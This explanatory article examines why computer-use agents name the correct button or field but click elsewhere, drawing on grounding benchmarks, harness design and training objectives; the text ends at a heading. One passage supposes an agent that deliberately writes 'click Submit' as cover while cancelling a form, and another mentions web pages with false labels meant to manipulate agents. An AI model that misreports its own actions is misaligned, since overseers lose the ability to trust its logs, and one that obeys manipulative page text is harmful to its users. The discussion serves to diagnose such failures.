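# When a computer-use agent names the right target but clicks the wrong place

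## How a computer-use agent names a target and clicks it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its screen, using mouse and keyboard actions. A user gives it a task in words, such as filing an expense claim, and a language model that can also read images works through the task one screen at a time. Most agents also produce text about the steps they take. This text is the narration, and it can be pages of reasoning or one short sentence shown to the user. The stated target is the button, link or field that the narration names. The executed click is the click that the computer receives, at a particular point or on a particular element.

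A computer-use agent's click should land on the element its narration names. Sometimes the narration names the right element but the click lands elsewhere, with no intent to mislead. The three main explanations are that the model locates targets imprecisely, that its words only weakly constrain its coordinates, and that the software between the model and the screen misplaces a click the model got right. Judging between them requires some knowledge of what passes between the model and the screen in a single step.

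### One step of the loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The harness, which is the software that carries out the model's actions, captures the screen and sends the image to the model along with the task. The model responds with text and one or more action calls. In Anthropic's sample response, one block contains a sentence about opening the web browser to find a picture of a cat, and the next contains a left click with the coordinate [512, 742]. The sample harness code skips every block that is not an action call, so it uses only the coordinate to place the click.

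The harness then performs the click and returns an acknowledgement, which can be as short as "OK". This confirms that a click happened but not what it hit. The next screenshot provides that information, but Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking. The model can also request several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, but a click on the wrong button raises no error, so the remaining actions still run. Google describes the same loop for its computer-use model, which takes a request and a screenshot and returns a suggested action such as a click at (x, y).

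### Coordinates and element labels

An action call can specify where to click in pixels or on a fixed grid. Anthropic's tool uses pixel coordinates, counted from the top left corner of the screenshot. Other models use a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the image, so the harness has to convert their coordinates to pixels.

Instead of giving coordinates, an agent can choose an element by its element label, a number or code attached to it. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a companion to the desktop tool for work inside web pages, accepts either form. The harness reads the page's accessibility tree, a structured description of its contents, and returns a list of labeled elements, such as a search button labeled ref_4. The model sends back ref_4, and the harness looks up the element and clicks it. Playwright, a browser-automation library, works the same way. In an example from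 its documentation, the agent clicks a Submit button labeled e12 by sending "e12". Labels can also be drawn on the screenshot. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AppAgent, a phone agent that overlays semi-transparent numbers on the screenshot, and the model answers with a number.

Labels still work after small shifts in a page's layout, which is one reason Anthropic recommends them wherever the page has a usable tree. They don't help with drawings, embedded video or remote desktops, where the tree often has nothing to label. They also stop being valid when the page changes materially.

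An agent that selects its target by label doesn't need to give coordinates, but the label is still separate from the words describing the target. The schema for Microsoft's Playwright tool, as reproduced in Glama's *browser_click*, has one field for a human-readable description of the element, used to get permission for the click, and another for the reference that the browser acts on. A person can therefore approve "Submit button" when the reference belongs to something else.

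### One model or two

In the simpler of the two common designs, one model reads the screenshot and writes the narration followed by the coordinates in the same response. It generates the response one token (a fragment of a word or number) at a time, and each token depends on the image, the instruction and the tokens already written. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGrounder*, write the training objective of their click-locating model in exactly this form. The words "click Submit" can thus influence the coordinates that follow, but they do not determine them, since the format allows any pair of numbers after any sentence.

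The other design splits the work between two models. A planner, usually a large general-purpose model, describes the next action in words, and a separate model does the grounding, which means turning the description of an element into its screen position or identifier. Ma and colleagues call the planner's output the intended action ("click the button in the upper-left corner") and the grounding model's output the grounded action (a click at a coordinate). In their notation, the grounding model computes *A* = *f*(*P*, *S*), where *P* is the planner's sub-goal and *S* is the current screenshot. It does not receive anything the planner worked out about the task but left out of *P*.

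*ClawGUI* (2026) traces both designs to earlier pipelines that joined text recognition, image segmentation and painted marks to a commercial planner and accumulated errors from stage to stage. The two-model version persists partly because a model that plans well may not locate targets well. *GoClick* (2026) pairs a small grounding model with planners such as GPT-4o, arguing that proprietary models can reason well about a task and still be poor at producing coordinates. Shi and colleagues used the division as an experimental control by giving several grounding models the same GPT-4o planner, so that differences in task success reflected the grounding model alone.

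When an agent uses two models, the planner writes "click Submit" and a separate grounding model chooses the point. The grounding model may also have no way to decline. Under one prompt template in *JarvisGUI* (2026), the model must click the element and should guess the most likely place if it is unsure where to click. The click may therefore be a guess even when the planner's instruction sounds confident.

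### A Submit button missed by 16 pixels

In an invented example, a completed form on a 1920 × 1080 pixel screen ends in two buttons. Submit occupies x 900–980 and y 700–724, and Cancel is to its left, at x 810–890 and the same y range. The agent writes "click Submit" but outputs the point (884, 712), which is inside Cancel.

The vertical coordinate, 712, is the middle of the Submit button. The horizontal one falls 16 pixels short of the button's left edge, which is under 1% of the screen's width. But the gap between the buttons is only 10 pixels wide, so the click lands 6 pixels inside Cancel, and the computer discards the form. If the click had been only 5 pixels short, it would have landed in the gap, probably with no effect, and the agent could have tried again.

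When a click misses its target, it usually lands on another element. *ConClick* (2026) classified the errors of grounding models on five datasets and found that about 74% to 88% were of this kind. The rest landed on empty background.

Researchers score such clicks with the bounding box, the rectangle that encloses an element. A point (x, y) is a hit if x lies between the box's left and right edges and y lies between its top and bottom edges. Here x = 712 lies between 700 and 724, but y = 884 lies outside the range 900 to 980, so the click is a miss. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to targets as thin as the divider between two spreadsheet columns. Shi and colleagues also use the rule in training. They give a model 0.1 of the reward for choosing the right type of action and the other 0.9 only if the point also falls inside the box, so a miss by one pixel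 earns no more than a miss by half the screen.

The rule is convenient but imperfect, because interfaces often offer several ways to perform the same action. Clicking the words beside a checkbox usually ticks it, and a shop may link both a product's picture and its name to the same page. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore count a click as correct if, in the interface's current state, it has the same outcome that clicking inside the target's box normally produces.

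One study measured how often a target's box differs from the area that responds to clicks. It used a program that clicks hundreds of points on a page, records what each click does, and blocks any request that would alter the server. Some targets had pixels outside the box that did the same thing as the target, or pixels inside it that did nothing. These made up 17.7% of working targets on a code-hosting site and 31.2% on an online shop. The study then ran the clicks chosen by three strong grounding models. Of the clicks that the box test rejected, about one in five on the code site and one in three on the shop achieved the intended result anyway. The share was much lower, 6.4%, when people judged rejected clicks on screenshots from a standard benchmark that covers phones and desktop programs as well as the web. A count of misses based only on boxes therefore includes some harmless clicks,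 although the click on Cancel was not one of them.

### What counts as a mismatch

From here on, a "mismatch" is a step in which the agent names the right target but clicks somewhere else, without intending to mislead. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "grounding error" for a similar failure. Three other failures can lead to the same lost form.

The agent may choose the wrong target. For example, it misreads the task, writes "click Cancel" and clicks Cancel. The click matches the words, so a reader of the log can find the error by comparing the words with the task, without checking coordinates. Published categories do not always separate this error from a mismatch between the named target and the click. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a "UI element misclick" as any case where the agent selects a neighbouring or similar element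 although the right one is present, whether because the two look alike or because the model located the right one badly. Error counts for that category therefore combine wrong choices with mismatches.

A page can also deceive the agent. Suppose a site puts the label "Submit" on a control that deletes the form. The agent names Submit and clicks the middle of it. Anthropic warns developers that any page on the open web can contain text written to manipulate the model, and a false label is a simple example. In the log, the narration, the coordinate and the visible button all match. The discrepancy shows up only in the page's code or the next screenshot.

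The hardest case to exclude is an agent that knowingly misreports. If it meant to cancel the form and wrote "click Submit" as cover, the log of that step would contain the same sentence and the same point, (884, 712), as the log of an honest miss. Longer records help somewhat. Deliberate misses should tend to land on elements that serve some other goal, while accidental ones should land on neighbouring elements whether or not they are useful. An agent that missed by accident also has reason to correct itself once it sees the result. Neither sign is conclusive, because a scaling fault in the harness also pushes clicks in a consistent direction, and an honest agent can overlook a changed screen. The agent's reasoning is useful evidence of what it was trying to do, but it is the agent's own account, and the agent's honesty is in doubt.

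Many logs lack the information needed to detect a mismatch. The sample logging function in Anthropic's guide records each action's type, parameters and result, but not the narration to compare them against. The models that support the tool also omit their thinking text by default, and a developer has to request a summary of it. To distinguish most of these cases, a log would need to include the narration, the screenshot the model received, the coordinate it emitted, the point where the harness clicked, and the element at that point. If the emitted coordinate was right and the clicked point was wrong, the model did not cause the error.

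### The forms a mismatch takes

- Near miss: the click falls close to the stated target but outside its clickable area, as with Submit and Cancel.
- Invented location: the model describes the element correctly and gives coordinates that do not correspond to it, an error that *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) lists as "location hallucination".
- Wrong element label: the agent writes "click Submit" and passes the label that belongs to Cancel.
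- Wrong drag range: the agent names the right text or cells, but the drag starts or ends in the wrong place.
- Text typed into an unfocused field: the agent names the right field, its click fails to select it, and the text goes elsewhere.

A drag needs two correct points. Anthropic's browser tool accepts labels for clicks but only coordinates for drags, so an agent must give coordinates for both points. To select part of a sentence, it must start and end the drag between particular characters. Sacco and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, hit 90.2% of whole words but only 64.7% of insertion points between characters.

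Typing doesn't specify a location. Anthropic's type action enters text wherever the keyboard focus is, so it relies on an earlier click to put the focus in the right place. Suppose an agent has just filled in an account number, writes "enter 250 in the Amount field", clicks slightly below that field and types. If the click lands on inert background and the focus stays in the account number field, the digits go onto the end of the account number, even though the harness correctly reports that it typed 250.

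## The view that agents locate targets too imprecisely

On this view, a mismatch occurs because the agent locates the target too imprecisely. Recognising a button and locating it exactly in an image are different skills, and models have been better at the first. If that is right, a person who follows the agent's words should succeed at steps where the agent's own choice of element fails. Misses should also become more common as targets get smaller. Researchers have tested both predictions.

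### People carrying out GPT-4V's instructions

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), Zheng, Gou and colleagues built SeeAct, a web agent that ran on GPT-4V, then the most advanced publicly available model that could read images. They tested it on Mind2Web, a collection of more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. For each step, it includes a saved copy of the page and the action a human annotator took. GPT-4V received the screenshot, the task and the earlier actions, and wrote what to do next. On a truck-rental site, for instance, it might write that the next step was to move the cursor over the "Find Your Truck" button and click.

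Something then had to turn this description into an action on one element of the page, and the test pages contained about 500 to 600 elements on average. Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of doing it:

- Attributes: GPT-4V also wrote down the element's type and exact text, and a program searched the page's code for a match.
- Drawn labels: a program drew numbered boxes around candidate elements on the screenshot, and GPT-4V answered with a number.
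- Text choices: GPT-4V picked from a multiple-choice list in which a snippet of page code stood for each element.
- Human "oracle": annotators read the description and identified the action that GPT-4V meant.

A step counted as a success only if both the element and the operation (clicking, typing or selecting) matched the recorded action. The three test splits covered new tasks, new websites and new subject areas.

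| From description to action | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Drawn labels | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Text choices | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Human oracle | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GPT-4V did essentially the same work in every row until it had described the action, and only the conversion of that description differed. When the human (oracle) version failed, the description was at fault because it named the wrong thing, was too vague to act on, or named something sensible that differed from the recorded route. When people could act on a description correctly and GPT-4V could not, the model had named the right element but failed to select it, which is a mismatch. Subtracting a GPT-4V row from the oracle row therefore estimates how often mismatches happened. The difference is 38 to 51 percentage points for drawn labels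 and 20 to 32 for text choices.

The estimate may be somewhat high. If GPT-4V describes its target as "the search button" on a page with two of them, an annotator can use common sense to pick the right one, and the model then gets credit for an ambiguous description.

The sample was also small, at 30 tasks per split. The scores are averages over tasks, so a single task can move a figure by up to 3.3 points. That is enough to explain the difference between 61.9% and 65.0%, but not a gap of 38 points. Zheng and colleagues also ran the text-choice version on the full splits, which have between 142 and 694 tasks, and this provides a partial check. The text-choice version scored 40.2%, 32.4% and 36.8% there, within about five points of its scores on the small samples. They ran the human version only on the small samples.

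The gap was smaller on live websites. GPT-4V completed 51.1% of 90 tasks when a person carried out its intended actions and 37.8% with text choices, a difference of 12 tasks. The gap grew on longer tasks, which the researchers attributed to grounding errors carrying over into later steps.

### Why GPT-4V gave the wrong number

The same researchers examined errors with drawn labels in a random sample of 100 steps where GPT-4V had described the right action but chosen the wrong element. In 54%, the target had no box or number on the image. The prompt told the model to answer "NA" in that case and not to make anything up, but GPT-4V wrote that the target had a box and gave a number for it. In the other 46%, GPT-4V found the target in its box but gave the number of another box, often a neighbouring one. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to weakness in judging relative position within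 an image.

Only the 46% fully fit the view that agents locate targets too imprecisely. The invented numbers partly result from how the experiment prepared its images. A small ranking model cut each page down to 50 candidate elements, which the researchers then presented in groups of 17. A target could be missing from an image because the ranking model had dropped it or because it belonged to a different group. When the target was missing, no number on the image would have produced the right click, though GPT-4V should still have declined to answer.

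The average gap between drawn labels and the human oracle is about 44 points. If the proportions in the sample of 100 errors held across that gap, position errors would account for roughly 20 of those points, or one step in five. This estimate is rough because the sample may not be typical of all three splits, but the effect is still large after excluding the invented numbers.

Text choices failed in a different way. Web pages often contain several elements with identical code, such as a row of "Schedule" buttons, and GPT-4V tended to pick the first option that seemed to fit. Its description usually included the button's location, since the prompt asked for it. A person could use that information, but a list of identical code snippets contained little to match it against.

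None of these methods required GPT-4V to give coordinates. Zheng and colleagues did test one model that could give them, CogAgent, which completed between 13.4% and 17.6% of steps. But CogAgent also had to decide what to do at each step, so its low score could reflect poor planning, inaccurate coordinates, or both. Tests that remove the planning give better evidence of how accurately a model gives coordinates.

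### Small targets on large screens

In these tests, a model receives a screenshot and a short instruction and returns a point. ScreenSpot, from 2024, has 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens. ScreenSpot-v2 is a corrected edition with new annotations and the same number of instructions, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026).

In *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) argued that the original ScreenSpot was too easy, partly because many of its images are crops from a larger screen, which makes the target look bigger than it would in use. For their own benchmark, they recruited people with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. During their normal work, these experts pressed a shortcut key to capture the screen, then drew a box around a control and wrote an instruction for it on the spot. At least two annotators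 reviewed each instruction and resolved any ambiguity so that it fitted only one target.

The resulting benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications and three operating systems. Li and colleagues preferred screens larger than 1920 × 1080 pixels and turned off display scaling, the setting that enlarges controls on dense monitors. Where an expert used two monitors, the screenshot covers both. In *ScreenSpot Pro Lite*, a 500-item subset of the benchmark, the images are about 1,920 to 6,020 pixels wide.

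Scoring follows the bounding-box rule, and if a model returns a box instead of a point, its centre is used as the point. Nothing else affects the score, so the benchmark is a fairly pure test of location. *Bel* (2026) describes a widely reusable version of the scoring script that reads only the point. With this script, a small model that copied placeholder text from the prompt instead of naming an action still scored a hit if its point was correct.

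The average target fills 2.01% of the image in ScreenSpot and 0.07% in ScreenSpot-Pro. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, 0.07% is about 5,800 pixels, or a square roughly 76 pixels wide. At 2.01%, the square would be about 408 pixels wide, larger than most things people click. The Submit button in the earlier example measures 80 by 24 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen, which is 0.09% of the screen. So although the software in ScreenSpot-Pro is specialised, the size of its targets relative to the screen is not unusual.

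Models do much worse on the smaller targets. The largest model in *Seg2Click* (2026) hits 94.10% of targets in ScreenSpot-v2 but only 55.22% in ScreenSpot-Pro, and the model in *GroundAnything* (2026) drops from 95.60% to 75.96%. These drops reflect unfamiliar, crowded software as well as target size. Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by grouping the targets within ScreenSpot-v2 by their size relative to the image. All four models they examined became less accurate as the targets got smaller.

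Size is only part of the difficulty, because icons are much harder to locate than text. When ScreenSpot-Pro appeared, the best model on it, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 28.1% of text targets and 4.0% of icons. The gap has persisted despite large improvements. In *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), further training raised one model's accuracy from 41.2% to 72.0% on text, but only from 16.2% to 32.9% on icons. Li and colleagues suggest that professional icons have meanings that rarely appear in the web data used to train models. A model may thus correctly write "click the Extrude tool" without recognizing the tool's icon. More precise aim would not fix the resulting mismatch between the named target and the click.

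Some icon errors seem to occur because the model can't see the icon clearly. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL hit 35.8% of the icons in office software from a single view of the screen, and 67.9% when it could inspect selected regions. For icons in engineering software, the figures were 14.1% and 40.6%. The model had the same knowledge of icons in both conditions, so it must have been able to recognise many of those it missed in the single view. Even with inspection, it still missed more than half of the engineering icons.

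The earlier finding that most grounding errors land on another element is hard to interpret because these errors can have two causes. In a crowded toolbar, an agent may aim at the right icon and miss by a few pixels, or it may click accurately on the wrong icon. The click's distance from the target helps to distinguish these cases, but less so when the two icons are adjacent.

### What shrinking the screenshot does

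Most models accept images only up to a certain size, so larger screenshots have to be shrunk. Li and colleagues give limits of 448 × 448 pixels for QwenVL and 1344 × 1344 for UGround, two of the models they tested. The limits have since risen, but the ScreenSpot-Pro tests in *Bel* still shrank each screenshot to at most 1568 pixels on its longest side. The model picks a point on the small image, and software scales that point back up to the real screen.

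Suppose the Submit and Cancel buttons, 10 pixels apart, are at the same pixel positions as before, but on a 3840 × 2160 screen. The table shows the effect of shrinking the screenshot proportionally, and how far a model aiming for the centre of Submit can stray on the image it receives if the software scales the point back correctly.

| Width of the image | Submit's size on the image | Vertical slip that misses Submit | Leftward slip that hits Cancel |
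|---|---|---|---|
| 3840 pixels | 80 × 24 | 13 pixels | 51 pixels |
| 1568 pixels | 33 × 10 | 5 pixels | 21 pixels |
| 448 pixels | 9 × 3 | 2 pixels | 6 pixels |

At full size, a click with a vertical error of 5 pixels still hits the button. On the 1568-pixel image, each pixel spans about 2.4 screen pixels, so the same error becomes 12.2 pixels on the screen and the click just misses the button. On the 448-pixel image, the error becomes 43 pixels.

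Shrinking also destroys detail, and scaling the coordinates back up does not restore it. A button 3 pixels high has no room for legible letters, so the model might not be able to tell Submit from Cancel. It could still write "click Submit", because forms usually have such a button and the task calls for one.

The arithmetic depends on a model's error staying about the same in image pixels when the image shrinks. If the error shrank along with the image, the smaller size would not reduce accuracy. Evidence from ScreenSpot-Pro suggests that size does matter. OS-Atlas-7B's score rose from 18.9% to 40.2% when Li and colleagues cropped the area around its first guess and had it try again with the same instruction and target. The crop removed distractions as well as enlarging the target, so magnification may not explain the whole gain.

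Rounding matters less. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, one step of the 0-to-1000 grid that some models use covers 3.84 pixels. Rounding to the nearest step moves the click by at most 2 pixels, which is trivial for a target 76 pixels wide but could matter for a divider between spreadsheet columns.

### From 18.9% to more than 90%

When Li and colleagues released ScreenSpot-Pro in January 2025, the best single model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%, and GPT-4o scored 0.8%. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o suggest in words which parts of the screen to search and which controls were likely to be near the target, while OS-Atlas-7B did the pointing. Together the two models scored 48.1%. Much of the gain came from cropping, since OS-Atlas-7B reached 40.2% with cropping but without GPT-4o. The remaining 8 points are hard to explain unless GPT-4o could interpret the layout of the screens, even though it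 was bad at pointing to targets on them.

The highest scores are now above 90%. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 92.7% for that model without tools. *GroundAnything* lists 93.17% for the same model, a difference of seven or eight targets, but cautions against reading too much into results when the prompt or test procedure is uncertain. *MHVF* (2026) collects results reported elsewhere, including 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping.

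| System | ScreenSpot-Pro score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.8% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B alone | 18.9% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B, search guided by GPT-4o | 48.1% | Li and colleagues |
| Seg2Click-9B | 55.2% | *Seg2Click* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping | 87.9% | *MHVF* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | OpenAI |

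These numbers are not strictly comparable. OpenAI tested its own models in its research environment or through its developer interface, and reported each model's best score across reasoning effort levels. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as the same model with fewer safeguards. The benchmark's data has also been public since early 2025, so newer models may have seen some of it in training. Still, the rise from 18.9% to 92.7% is far too large for differences in procedure to explain.

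Imprecise locating is therefore a much weaker general explanation for the strongest models than it was in early 2025, but it still causes some misses. A score of 92.7% leaves about 115 misses in 1,581 attempts. If every click were as hard as the average ScreenSpot-Pro target and misses were independent, an agent with that score would have a 78% chance of missing at least once in 20 clicks. The true figure should be lower because most clicks in everyday software are easier, but a score in the nineties does not make misses rare over a long task.

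Some targets also remain difficult for high-scoring models. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro but hit only 64.7% of insertion points between characters in the PointerBench tests described earlier. Many agents also run on smaller or older models, whose scores are closer to 50% or 75%.

Clicks still seem to cause trouble in complete tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) evaluated agents on more than 300 computer tasks, divided into over 2,800 subgoals to show partial progress. It lists click-based mistakes among the main ways current models fail, and even Claude Opus 5, one of the top performers, scored 75.7%. However, like the misclick category discussed earlier, this category can also include wrongly chosen targets.

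### Targets that someone else has named

In ScreenSpot and its successors, a person decides what to click and writes the instruction, and the model only has to find the target. Li and colleagues deliberately left planning out of ScreenSpot-Pro because of possible legal risks from the software's licences. A score of 92.7% therefore measures how often a model hits a target that someone else has named, whereas the mismatch concerns targets that the agent has named itself.

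ScreenSpot-Pro most closely resembles the two-model design, in which the grounding model receives its target from a separate planner. But nobody reviews a planner's instructions for ambiguity. A planner might write "click the Schedule button" for a page with five Schedule buttons, an instruction that ScreenSpot-Pro's annotators would have rejected as ambiguous.

A single model's hit rate when it works as an agent could be higher or lower than its benchmark score. An agent chooses its own targets, and it may tend to choose controls that it can see clearly, which would raise its hit rate. It may also have to keep track of earlier screens and actions during a long task, which could lower its hit rate and which a benchmark with one image and one short instruction doesn't require. The benchmark score alone cannot show which effect is larger.

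SeeAct tested descriptions that the model had written itself, so the experiment still matters despite its age. But it used numbered boxes and text choices to identify targets, and its model is several generations old. A closer test would have people mark the element that a current agent names in its narration, then check whether the agent's coordinates fall inside that element.

Target size cannot explain one result in ScreenSpot-Pro. Li and colleagues translated every instruction into Chinese and ran the models again on the same screenshots, so the targets were just as small and the images just as detailed. OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy fell from 18.9% to 16.8%, while UGround's fell from 16.5% to 7.7%. Part of the drop may reflect the models' limited ability in Chinese, but rewording instructions in English can also lower accuracy. Where a model clicks therefore depends on how the target is described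 as well as on how well the model can see it.

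## The view that the stated target does not determine the coordinates

A model can describe a button correctly, down to the items above and below it, and then give coordinates for a different part of the screen. Such cases suggest that the model's words and its coordinates are only loosely connected. The distance of the misses helps distinguish this explanation from imprecise locating, which should usually produce small misses. If the coordinates don't follow from the words, the model can miss by any distance.

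### Coordinates written as text

Most models that locate elements write the click's coordinates as text, according to *GUI-AIMA* (2025). *GUI-Actor* (2025) gives the example of a click command with x=0.123 and y=0.234. UI-TARS 1.5, an openly released computer-use model, writes a thought first and then the click command. Each digit of the coordinates is a separate token, as Neo, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*.

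The first digit matters most. In the earlier example, the agent needed an x value between 900 and 980 to hit Submit, and it wrote 884. If it wrote one digit at a time, it had already missed when it wrote the 8, because the largest three-digit number that starts with 8 is 899, one pixel short of the button.

The model also has to learn which coordinates correspond to which places in the image. It receives the screenshot as a grid of small patches, each with a signal that marks its position, and must convert those signals into decimal digits. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) calls this conversion an implicit mapping and attributes to it both low accuracy and failures when the screen resolution changes.

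The number format a model uses for coordinates can greatly affect its accuracy. In early 2025, Zhang, Gao and Xu asked models to locate elements on the phone screens in ScreenSpot and varied only the form of the answer (*Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*). Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 50.2% of the time when it gave a box on a fixed scale, but only 14.9% of the time in pixels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 27.5% to 2.8%. The screens and targets were the same, so poor recognition of the elements cannot explain the difference. Part of the difference may come from software, because pixel coordinates go wrong if a service resizes the screenshot before the model receives it. Both models are now old. *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025) describes a similar gap between what general-purpose models can locate internally and the coordinates they write.

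### What the training signal checks

Developers usually train these models first on recorded steps and then, often, with reinforcement learning. Neither method necessarily includes a check that the coordinates match the stated target.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, set out the first method in detail. Let *x* be the task, history and screenshot, *c* the reasoning, *a* the rest of the action (including a short description of it) and *g* the coordinates. In its standard form, training raises the sum

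log P(*c* | *x*) + log P(*a* | *x*, *c*) + log P(*g* | *x*, *c*, *a*),

averaged over the tokens. The last term makes the coordinates depend on the words, so a model can learn to keep the two consistent. But *x* is in that term as well. If the model can predict the recorded click from the screenshot and the task alone, it can do well on the last term while ignoring its own reasoning.

The coordinates also make up very little of the text. Reasoning in the GUI-Libra training set averages 210 tokens per step, and two three-digit coordinates add six digits, or under 3% of the total. To counter this imbalance, Yang and colleagues give coordinate tokens four times the weight of reasoning tokens, and other action tokens twice the weight of reasoning tokens. This kind of training also doesn't account for how far a wrong digit is from the right one. When the right digit is 9, favouring 8 is penalised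 as much as favouring 1.

In the second method, the model produces several answers and a program scores each one. The GUI-Libra program gives 0.1 for a valid format and 0.9 for a correct action, which for a click means the right action type and a point inside the recorded box. It doesn't score the description. If Submit is the recorded target, an answer that says "click Cancel" but gives a point inside Submit scores 1.0, while an answer that says "click Submit" but gives a point inside Cancel scores 0.1, the same as any other miss in a valid format.

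This reward discourages mismatches between the stated target and the click only because it discourages every wrong click. The two agree when both are right, but they may not agree on unfamiliar screens, where accuracy is lower and nothing else in the reward encourages them to match.

Some training data also pair a description of one element with a click on another. Few recordings of people using software include their reasoning, so developers often have a language model write it afterwards. In the GUI-Libra pipeline, a model generates the reasoning and the name of the target, while the coordinates come from the original recording, so an error in the recorded coordinates creates a mismatch. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone tasks, has errors in action types or coordinates.

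The researchers filtered their data in two passes, which cut it from about 170,000 steps to 81,000. First, they dropped steps where a model's repeated predictions rarely matched the recorded action. Then a larger model drew a box around the named target, and they kept a step only if the recorded click fell inside it. The second pass checks for clicks that miss the named target, although the larger model's mistakes would also remove some good examples.

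### Three models and two ways of naming a target

*GUI-Perturbed* tested whether models that click accurately on an element identified by name can still do so when the instruction identifies it by position. The three models tested each have seven billion parameters and are based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that reads images and text. UI-TARS-1.5-7B adds training on about 50 billion tokens of interface data. GTA1-7B starts from UI-TARS-1.5 and adds training that rewards correct clicks. Because the three share an architecture and a base model, differences between them come from the later training.

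The test has 390 steps from Mind2Web, the dataset used in SeeAct's experiments. A program rendered each saved page in four versions: unchanged, with altered styles and button order, at 70% zoom, and with smaller text. For every step, it generated a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". The researchers checked the steps by hand and rejected any with a wrong bounding box or an ambiguous instruction. They then tested each model on every combination of page version and instruction type, with and without written reasoning, for a total of 16 conditions.

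The table gives the share of clicks inside the target's box, averaged over the runs with and without reasoning.

| Model | Direct | Relational | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |

On the unchanged pages, the models' accuracy fell by 42, 56 and 27 percentage points, respectively, with relational instructions. The targets kept their size and position, and UI-TARS-1.5 hit 91% of them when the instructions named them, so poor vision is not the main reason for the drop.

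These drops do not measure mismatches, however. To follow "the button above 'Email'", a model must first work out which button that is. If it picks the wrong one and clicks it accurately, it has chosen the wrong target, which is not a mismatch. Half of the runs also had no written reasoning, so there was no stated target to compare with the click. The drops do matter for two-model agents, because their planners may describe a target by its position.

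Interface training did not always help with relational instructions. UI-TARS-1.5 was better than its base model on direct instructions but 10 points worse on relational ones. GTA1 did far better than either. After further training on as many as 24,935 steps from altered pages, UI-TARS-1.5's average accuracy fell. That training changed only 0.042% of the model's parameters, though, so heavier training might have worked.

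The 70% zoom lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and 9 of 12 comparisons were statistically significant. Across all models and conditions, 485 clicks went from right to wrong and 241 from wrong to right. *GUI-Perturbed* attributes the drop to memorised positions, and reports clicks that landed where the target would have been at the original scale. If that is the main cause, the coordinates partly reflect those memorised positions instead of the current screen. But the zoom also shrinks each target to 49% of its former area, which would lower accuracy if the models locate targets imprecisely, even without memorisation. The experiment cannot separate the two causes.

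Restyling changed the outcome of 14.9% of clicks, nearly as many as zoom did, but overall accuracy hardly changed because 378 clicks got worse and 320 got better. Many clicks were therefore sensitive to page features unrelated to the target's identity.

### "Notifications" and other invented locations

Individual failures are the clearest evidence that the stated target and the coordinates are only loosely connected. In one, the instruction was to click "Notifications" in a settings menu. The model correctly wrote that the entry was in the left sidebar, just below "Privacy and data" and above "Security and logins", but the coordinates it gave did not match the entry.

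*GUI-Perturbed* distinguishes such location hallucinations from click region errors, which are roughly the near misses defined earlier. In its example of a click region error, the model missed a "Done" button. The paper suggests that refining the coordinates may fix click region errors, but it interprets location hallucinations as a disconnect between reasoning and action.

Misreading is unlikely to explain the "Notifications" case, because the model had read the entry and both its neighbours. A model can know the order of a menu without knowing the pixel height of each line, so this one may have had an accurate list of the entries but a poor estimate of where the list was on the screen.

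The categories come from a qualitative review of selected failures, and *GUI-Perturbed* gives no count for any of them. It also does not define how far off a click must be to count as a location hallucination rather than a click region error. The "Done" example contains only a click command, so the instruction is the only evidence that the model had identified the button.

Two other examples in *GUI-Perturbed* also begin with the model naming the right target. In one, the requested link was to the left of "Side effects". The model correctly named "Interactions" but clicked a link on the right. *GUI-Perturbed* classifies this as a spatial reasoning error, but it is a mismatch in the sense used here because only the click was wrong.

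In the other example, the target was a "Verizon" image. The model named it, added that it was "at the bottom of the product details section", and then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen. Here the loose phrase about position, not the element's name, seems to have influenced the coordinates. When the link between words and coordinates is weak, the model may therefore choose coordinates without using its description, or it may use the wrong part of it.

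### Whether writing out the reasoning first helps

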